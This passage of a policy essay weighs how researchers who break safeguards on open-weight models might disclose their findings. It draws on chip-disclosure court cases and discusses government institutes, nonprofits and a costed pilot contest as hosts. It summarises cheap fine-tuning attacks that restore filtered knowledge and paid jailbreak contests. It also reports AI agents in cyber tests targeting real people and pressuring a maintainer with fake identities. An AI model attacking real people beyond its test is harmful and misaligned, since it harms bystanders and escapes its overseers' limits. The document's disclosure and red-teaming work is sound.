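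The decision is much harder if the safeguard was the reason release seemed acceptable. Suppose Northfield's own tests had shown that Heron without its safeguard could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and Northfield released the weights only because it trusted the safeguard. Suppose also that no unprotected model of similar ability exists. The public then urgently needs to know that the safeguard failed, and misusers have a great deal to gain from learning how.

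In that case the breaker should announce the failure, the general kind of attack and its cost as soon as those notified privately have had time to act. The breaker should give the method and code to a few independent checkers, who should confirm publicly that the attack works within the threat model. The breaker should withhold both from everyone else until unprotected models are as capable as the broken one, and should never post the modified weights.

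When only a chosen group sees the full details of a break, other researchers can't check the result, and people may suspect that the group favors well-known laboratories. The breaker can publish only a short note at first and has to wait to publish a full paper. Secrecy may also fail. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a publication without code often prompts further work that makes the attack easier to use.

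Developers and breakers also have opposite reasons to misjudge which kind of model they are dealing with. A developer can avoid embarrassment by exaggerating the danger of publication, and a breaker can publish sooner by playing it down. They can settle part of the dispute by looking for an unprotected model that does equally well on the relevant tests. They should also check what the developer said when it released the model. According to OpenAI, for example, gpt-oss-120b stays below the company's threshold for high capability even without its refusals, so a method for removing them wouldn't create the kind of danger the threshold is meant to identify.

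### MIFARE Classic: a court allows publication

A developer that disagrees with a breaker's decision could ask a court to stop publication. Chip and car companies have tried this twice with academic papers about hardware they couldn't quickly fix. One court blocked publication and the other allowed it.

The MIFARE Classic chip, made by the Dutch company NXP, was used in public transport cards in the Netherlands and London and in passes for many buildings. In March 2008, researchers led by Bart Jacobs at Radboud University showed that its security was flawed. The university says it immediately told NXP and the Dutch government about the flaw in confidence (Radboud University Nijmegen, 2008). The researchers withheld the details, which they planned to publish in October, and sent NXP the paper in June. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, the university offered to let an arbitrator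 decide the publication date, but NXP did not accept.

NXP sued in July. According to Tech Monitor, the company argued that publishing the details would mainly help criminals, because a chip maker, unlike a software maker, can't issue a patch immediately. A developer of released weights could make almost the same argument.

The court in Arnhem rejected it on July 18. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* summarizes the reasoning. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to publish research, and a court may restrict it only if a pressing social need is convincingly shown. The court found that the researchers had acted with due care and that informing the public would help people take measures against the risk. It held that any damage to NXP would come from producing a flawed chip, which was NXP's own responsibility.

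The secret was also not very secure. SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008) reports the researchers' point that copies of the chip had been on sale since 2004. The ruling allowed the researchers to present their paper at a conference in Málaga that October. NXP said that replacing the system would take some customers months and others years, so many would still be using the flawed chip when the details came out.

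### Megamos: a court blocks publication

Megamos Crypto is a chip in car keys that prevents the engine from starting without the right key. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) describes several weaknesses in the chip, including one in the design of its secret algorithm. The manufacturer, EM, claimed to have sold more than 100 million immobilizer chips, including Megamos. The researchers told EM about the weaknesses in November 2012, nine months before they planned to publish. Volkswagen, which used the chip, learned of the paper in May 2013 and sued.

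On June 25, 2013, the High Court in London temporarily barred publication of the key sections. Communications of the ACM reports that the judge recognized the value of academic free speech but said "there is another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars."

The legal ground was narrower than this remark suggests. Volkswagen's claim was about a trade secret, the algorithm the researchers had worked out from a commercial program for making car keys. The judge thought the program's maker had probably misused the secret and the researchers should have realized this. He also had to consider, according to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, whether the companies were likely to win at a full trial, and he thought they probably were. Volkswagen had asked the researchers to take the sensitive material out of the paper, and they had refused.

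The lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson criticized the ruling in an article that the legal blog barnoldlaw (2013) quotes at length. They noted that the key-making program cost €1,000 and that a laboratory could have extracted the algorithm from the chip for about €50,000. An organized gang of car thieves could afford either, so the ruling may have kept little from the most capable criminals. Verdult and colleagues also report that local police already suspected thieves of using special devices to get past immobilizers, though this doesn't show that anyone had broken Megamos.

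Carolina and Paterson also thought that the judge had misunderstood responsible disclosure (also called coordinated disclosure) when he criticized the researchers for refusing to wait longer. The practice includes a publication date set in advance, typically six weeks after researchers report a software flaw and six months after they report a hardware flaw, because a company with no deadline has little reason to act.

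The paper appeared in August 2015. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015) reports that Volkswagen agreed to publication once the researchers removed one sentence about part of the chip's calculations. SOLV, a Dutch law firm, quotes a passage from the paper in which the researchers said they understood that measures were by then in place against two of their three attacks. In that passage, they mention no measure against the third attack, which targets the algorithm itself. Nobody seems to have measured whether the two-year delay prevented any thefts, or whether publication in the Dutch case led to fraud.

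### What the rulings mean for a breaker

Both rulings were preliminary, and neither binds courts elsewhere. A breaker who uses only public weights and original attack methods would probably reveal no trade secret, so a developer would struggle to use Volkswagen's argument. The developer would have a better chance against someone who learned how the safeguard works from leaked files or under an NDA. The Dutch court's emphasis on due care is a good reason for breakers to keep records of every private notice and reply.

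Delaying publication did more for security in these cases than it would for released weights, because transport companies and carmakers wanted secure products and could use the time to replace or reconfigure their chips. A developer of released weights who asked for a two-year delay would have to show that the method gives people who want to misuse the model something they can't already get.

A breaker who agrees to delay publication can still prove that they found the attack first. While the court order was in force, Verdult and colleagues published a digital fingerprint of their paper, a string of characters calculated from its exact text. Anyone later given the original version could check it against the fingerprint, but the published version wouldn't match because the researchers agreed to remove a sentence. A breaker could do the same with a withheld method, though the fingerprint alone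 wouldn't show that the attack works.

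## Government institutes and independent bodies as hosts

A breaker who withholds a dangerous method needs a few independent people to confirm that it works. A prize challenge needs judges with no stake in the result, and someone other than the developer has to hold the developer's deposit. A single host organization could do all of this for released models, but none appears to do so yet.

### What a host has to do

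A host would have six jobs:

- Keep the test questions private, above all those about weapons.
- Rerun each attack on secure computers, since the host will be running a stranger's code next to hazardous material.
- Pay entrants, including those whose results embarrass a sponsor.
- Give entrants legal cover, at least through written permission from the defense's authors and the owner of the model they built on.
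- Warn the developers, platforms and companies that could act on a break.
- Publish a verdict on every defense, whatever the result.

The first two jobs suit an organization that is used to keeping secrets, but the last suits one with no reason to keep any.

### The UK institute's work on open weights

The obvious government candidate is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has studied open-weight safeguards for some time. In August 2025, AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rated the available protections based on the best guesses of AISI researchers. They thought keeping harmful material out of the training data and giving auditors full access to a model before release were among the most important. They rated current tamper-resistant fine-tuning, the approach behind TAR, lower and said attackers could undo it in minutes with dozens of training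 examples.

AISI has also helped to build a defense, working with Oxford University and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data without text about biological threats. AISI describes this filtering as over ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defenses added after training. Undoing the safeguard took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that this would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker has suitable data.

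Seven of the twelve researchers on that paper work at AISI. The team tested filtering on models that learn patterns in protein sequences, which developers usually release with open weights. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at most others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one high-end chip, or about $80. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

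Maiwald and colleagues published the failure, its cost and the full method, but withheld the model weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. They write that the result could help people misuse models, but that people need to know other safeguards are necessary. A government host could publish its verdicts in much the same way.

AISI shouldn't judge a challenge against *Deep Ignorance*, because AISI researchers helped write the paper. However, the protein paper is some evidence that AISI staff will publish unfavorable results about an approach they helped develop.

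A host would also have to decide how to measure an attack. Casper and colleagues, four of whom were at AISI, report that there is no standard procedure for tampering tests, and that different researchers measure attacks by tokens, steps, computing or effort. They warn that without common tests, developers may game the evaluations with superficial safeguards.

### The contests so far

Neither AISI nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), appears to have sponsored a contest on tampering with weights. AISI's list of posts as of mid-November 2026 includes a bounty for new ways to test models, but no such contest. Both institutes have worked on contests run by Gray Swan, a security company, in which people attacked AI agents without altering their weights.

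The first was the $171,800 agent challenge of spring 2025. AISI was its main sponsor, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. Gray Swan (2025) reports that AISI also helped calibrate the automated judge and decided every appeal. The US institute joined as a co-judge in the final week.

The second contest was about hijacking agents through prompt injection. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the institute contributed to the analysis method and will receive data including the entrants' attack strategies.

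| | Agent challenge, 2025 | Hijacking contest |
|---|---|---|
| Part played by the institutes | AISI sponsored and judged; the US institute co-judged | Both helped analyze the data |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Entrants | Thousands, of whom 161 won money | More than 400 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | More than 250,000 |
| Successful attacks | 62,000, with every model broken | At least one on every model |
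| Tampering with weights | No | No |

The first contest paid less than $3 per successful attack and about $1,070 per winner. Those rates were enough because an entrant could try a new prompt in minutes. They would attract few people if entrants had to design a fine-tuning attack, run it many times and document it.

A government-hosted tampering contest is only an idea, and nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for one. The closest proposal is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse, which would handle jailbreak reports rather than run contests.

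### How well the institutes fit the job

Government institutes are well suited to hold the hazardous questions. AISI argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into their tests. It also has experience working with models whose safeguards are switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which two such models from OpenAI took over a simulated company network.

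AISI has a mixed record on computer security. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that in July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents had targeted real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI has since tightened security, but in the December test a misconfigured router still gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

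AISI disclosed both faults itself, as a good host would. A tampering contest should also be easier to contain, because a fine-tuning script can run offline and the judges don't have to give the altered model any tools.

Money shouldn't be an obstacle. Besides the Gray Swan prizes, AISI and its partners run a research fund that had raised £27 million and supported 60 projects by February 2026. Legal protection is harder to provide, because an institute's contract with entrants would have the same gaps as a developer's safe harbor.

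The institutes can reach big developers quickly. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. For a released model, the useful contacts also include the hosting platforms, university groups and small companies that run it, and it is less clear that an AI institute knows whom to call at these organizations.

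AISI publishes unflattering results about named models, but seven of the 22 models in the Gray Swan contest stayed anonymous at their developers' request. A tampering contest couldn't allow anonymity, because its verdict is meant as a warning to people who use a particular model.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't specify what kind of organization should run their clearinghouse, but they describe how it would work. Finders would pass an identity check before submitting reports. Outside specialists would help grade each jailbreak against a standard written with input from all the leading developers. During the embargo, the clearinghouse would help developers share fixes, for example by storing data for training filters. Afterwards, it would pay the bounty and help the finder publish with credit. Its statistics would cover how often jailbreaks occur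 in each model, how serious they are, and how long fixes take.

People who find flaws in AI models need a neutral place to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Some of the clearinghouse's functions would carry over to released weights unchanged, while others depend on a developer who can fix the flaw.

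| Function | Does it depend on a fix? | Version for released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | No | Also accept reports about academic defenses |
| Grading | No | Grade the cost of the attack as well as the possible harm |
| Embargo | Yes, since its length allows for a fix | Set a date a few weeks away |
| Sharing fixes | Yes | Send the attack to developers planning to use the same safeguard |
| Credit and payment | Partly, since developers gain less from flaws they can't fix | Credit on the set date, with money from a state or charity |
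| Statistics | Time to fix does | Report the time taken to warn users and the cheapest known attack |

Grading would also be harder than for a hosted model. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on programs for reporting ways around safeguards, based partly on AISI's experience judging the Gray Swan contest. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the questions they left open, including how to judge severity without knowing how people have deployed a model. For released weights, nobody can know this for more than a fraction of the copies.

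The two agencies also warned that sorting through reports can be expensive, and advised developers to address known weaknesses before inviting more reports. A clearinghouse for released weights would save some of that expense by declining models whose developers never claimed any resistance to tampering.

### Universities, nonprofits and conferences

A consortium of universities could supply computers, lawyers and ethics committees, and would probably outlast any one grant. CERT/CC is already part of a university, and researchers from several universities built FLARE-AI. But the people who know how to judge a break also write defense and attack papers, and the field is so small that many entrants will be former students or rivals of the judges. The consortium could exclude judges with a recent connection to either side, but it might then have too few.

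A nonprofit can move faster and publish more bluntly. In July 2026, Gleave's organization FAR.AI ranked four leading models by how well their safeguards resisted known types of jailbreak. It ran 1,500 attacks on each under the same conditions, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 after spending about $58 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro after about $278. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. It named all four models and published the minimum standard it had used.

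These were hosted models, but the format would suit a comparison of tamper-resistant safeguards. The weak point is FAR.AI's independence, since it also tests models for OpenAI before release. That relationship may not have affected the ranking, and applying the same attacks to every model limits favoritism. But a nonprofit host should publish its sources of income with its results.

Conferences can already award academic credit, which is what breakers want most, and they can attach a verdict to the paper it concerns. But volunteers do most of the work around an annual deadline, and conferences have no secure computers or staff to warn a hosting platform mid-year. A conference could host a contest on harmless material, as SaTML did in 2024 with its contest on protecting a secret. For anything hazardous, it would do better to publish results that somebody else has checked.

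### Objections to a state host

Government institutes depend on developers for access to closed models. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, so a company that disliked AISI's findings could withhold its next model. This risk is smaller for released weights because an institute can download them. In 2026, AISI tested two Chinese open models without using their developers' own services, and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards had barely hindered the tests.

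A company like OpenAI, which releases both kinds of model, could still retaliate, but one recent case is mildly reassuring. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations. By December, AISI was testing the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards disabled, which would have been difficult without OpenAI's cooperation.

An institute might also classify a result. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings inform its daily work with national security partners. Before a contest opens, the institute could commit in writing to publish whether the defense failed and what resources the attack took, and an outside partner could hold a copy of the results. Entrants will have a good idea whether their own attacks worked, so a successful attack is unlikely to stay secret unless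 they have signed NDAs.

Some entrants will worry that an intelligence agency wants their attacks for its own use. The worry is reasonable, because the NCSC, which helped to review the network in AISI's December test, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. But a broken safeguard is less useful to spies than a software flaw. A software flaw can let them into other people's computers, whereas a broken safeguard lets them use their own copy of a model more freely, which a capable state could probably achieve without holding a contest. Agencies should therefore be only fairly weakly tempted to hoard breaks, though that may not persuade researchers who dislike doing any work for governments.

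Institutes change with governments too. Both the British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, and a new minister could cancel a contest halfway through. The host can protect entrants by depositing the prize money elsewhere at the start and naming a second organization, perhaps a foreign institute, to finish the judging. AISI (2026) describes a ten-member international network that completed its first guide to good practice in July. AISI has also published much of the design of its testing platform so that others can build their own.

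The hardest objection to answer is that a government contest will seem to certify any defense that survives. Readers already confuse contests with official evaluations. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* presents the 62,000 breaks in the Gray Swan contest as findings from AISI's own evaluations. A model that passes a test can also still be vulnerable. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that passing its test didn't make a model secure. Within a week, Gleave and Barton-Cooper cited a universal jailbreak that had got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

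An institute's verdict is less likely to be misread if it states how many teams tried, for how long and with what computing budget. It can also carry an expiry date, and the rules can forbid the developer to advertise it as government approval. Journalists and salespeople will still shorten it to "passed", which is a good reason for an institute not to be the public face of a contest. A university or nonprofit could control the rules, the prize money and the right to publish, while the institute kept the hazardous questions and tested the attacks on them.

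### A pilot with harmless material

A first contest doesn't need a government if the forbidden knowledge is harmless. Suppose a nonprofit asks the researchers who built one defense to remove knowledge of cheese-making from a small public model. Cheese-making is technical and involves growing microbes under controlled conditions, so it somewhat resembles the knowledge that real safeguards are meant to block, but it does no harm if the model retains it.

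The defense's developers publish the defended weights, their code and the exact claim that no attack using up to 20 hours on one high-end chip will restore 70% of the lost score while leaving the model useful. A dairy scientist writes 300 multiple-choice questions. Entrants get 100 of them, and the host keeps the other 200 for the final test. If the undefended model scores 80% and the defended one 30%, an attack has to raise the score to 65%. With 200 questions, chance will typically move a score near 65% by three or four points, so the host should publish the scores as well as who passed.

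Eight teams get eight weeks and a fee. Each may submit two attacks, and the host runs each attack ten times. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for such a chip, a full run costs $80. The whole contest could cost $100,000:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fees for eight teams, at $6,000 each | $48,000 |
| Prize | $20,000 |
| Computing for the teams' own experiments, at $500 each | $4,000 |
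| 160 official runs, at $80 each | $12,800 |
| Questions, judges, administration and the defenders' computing | $15,200 |

The prize goes to the cheapest successful attack or, if none succeeds, to the defenders. The defenders get two weeks to check the results and write a reply, and then the host publishes everything, including the code and the failed attempts. A verdict might read: "Three of eight teams broke the claim. The cheapest attack took three hours and cost $12," or, if nobody succeeds, "Eight teams failed to break the claim in eight weeks. Nobody tested larger budgets."

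The pilot would show whether $6,000 is enough to attract good teams, how often the two sides argue about the rules, and how much a verdict costs. It would be weaker evidence of how hard dangerous knowledge is to restore. Cheese-making is widely covered online and overlaps with ordinary cooking, so knowledge of it could be easier to restore than knowledge of weapons.

A second round could test that. The same researchers would apply their defense to a model stripped of hazardous biological knowledge, and the teams would hand their scripts to a government institute. The institute would supply the dangerous training data and questions, run the scripts on its own machines and return only the scores, so the teams would never see the material. If attacks that worked on cheese-making failed in this round, contests on harmless topics would be a poor substitute for contests on dangerous ones, and later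 rounds would need from the start a host that can keep the material secret.
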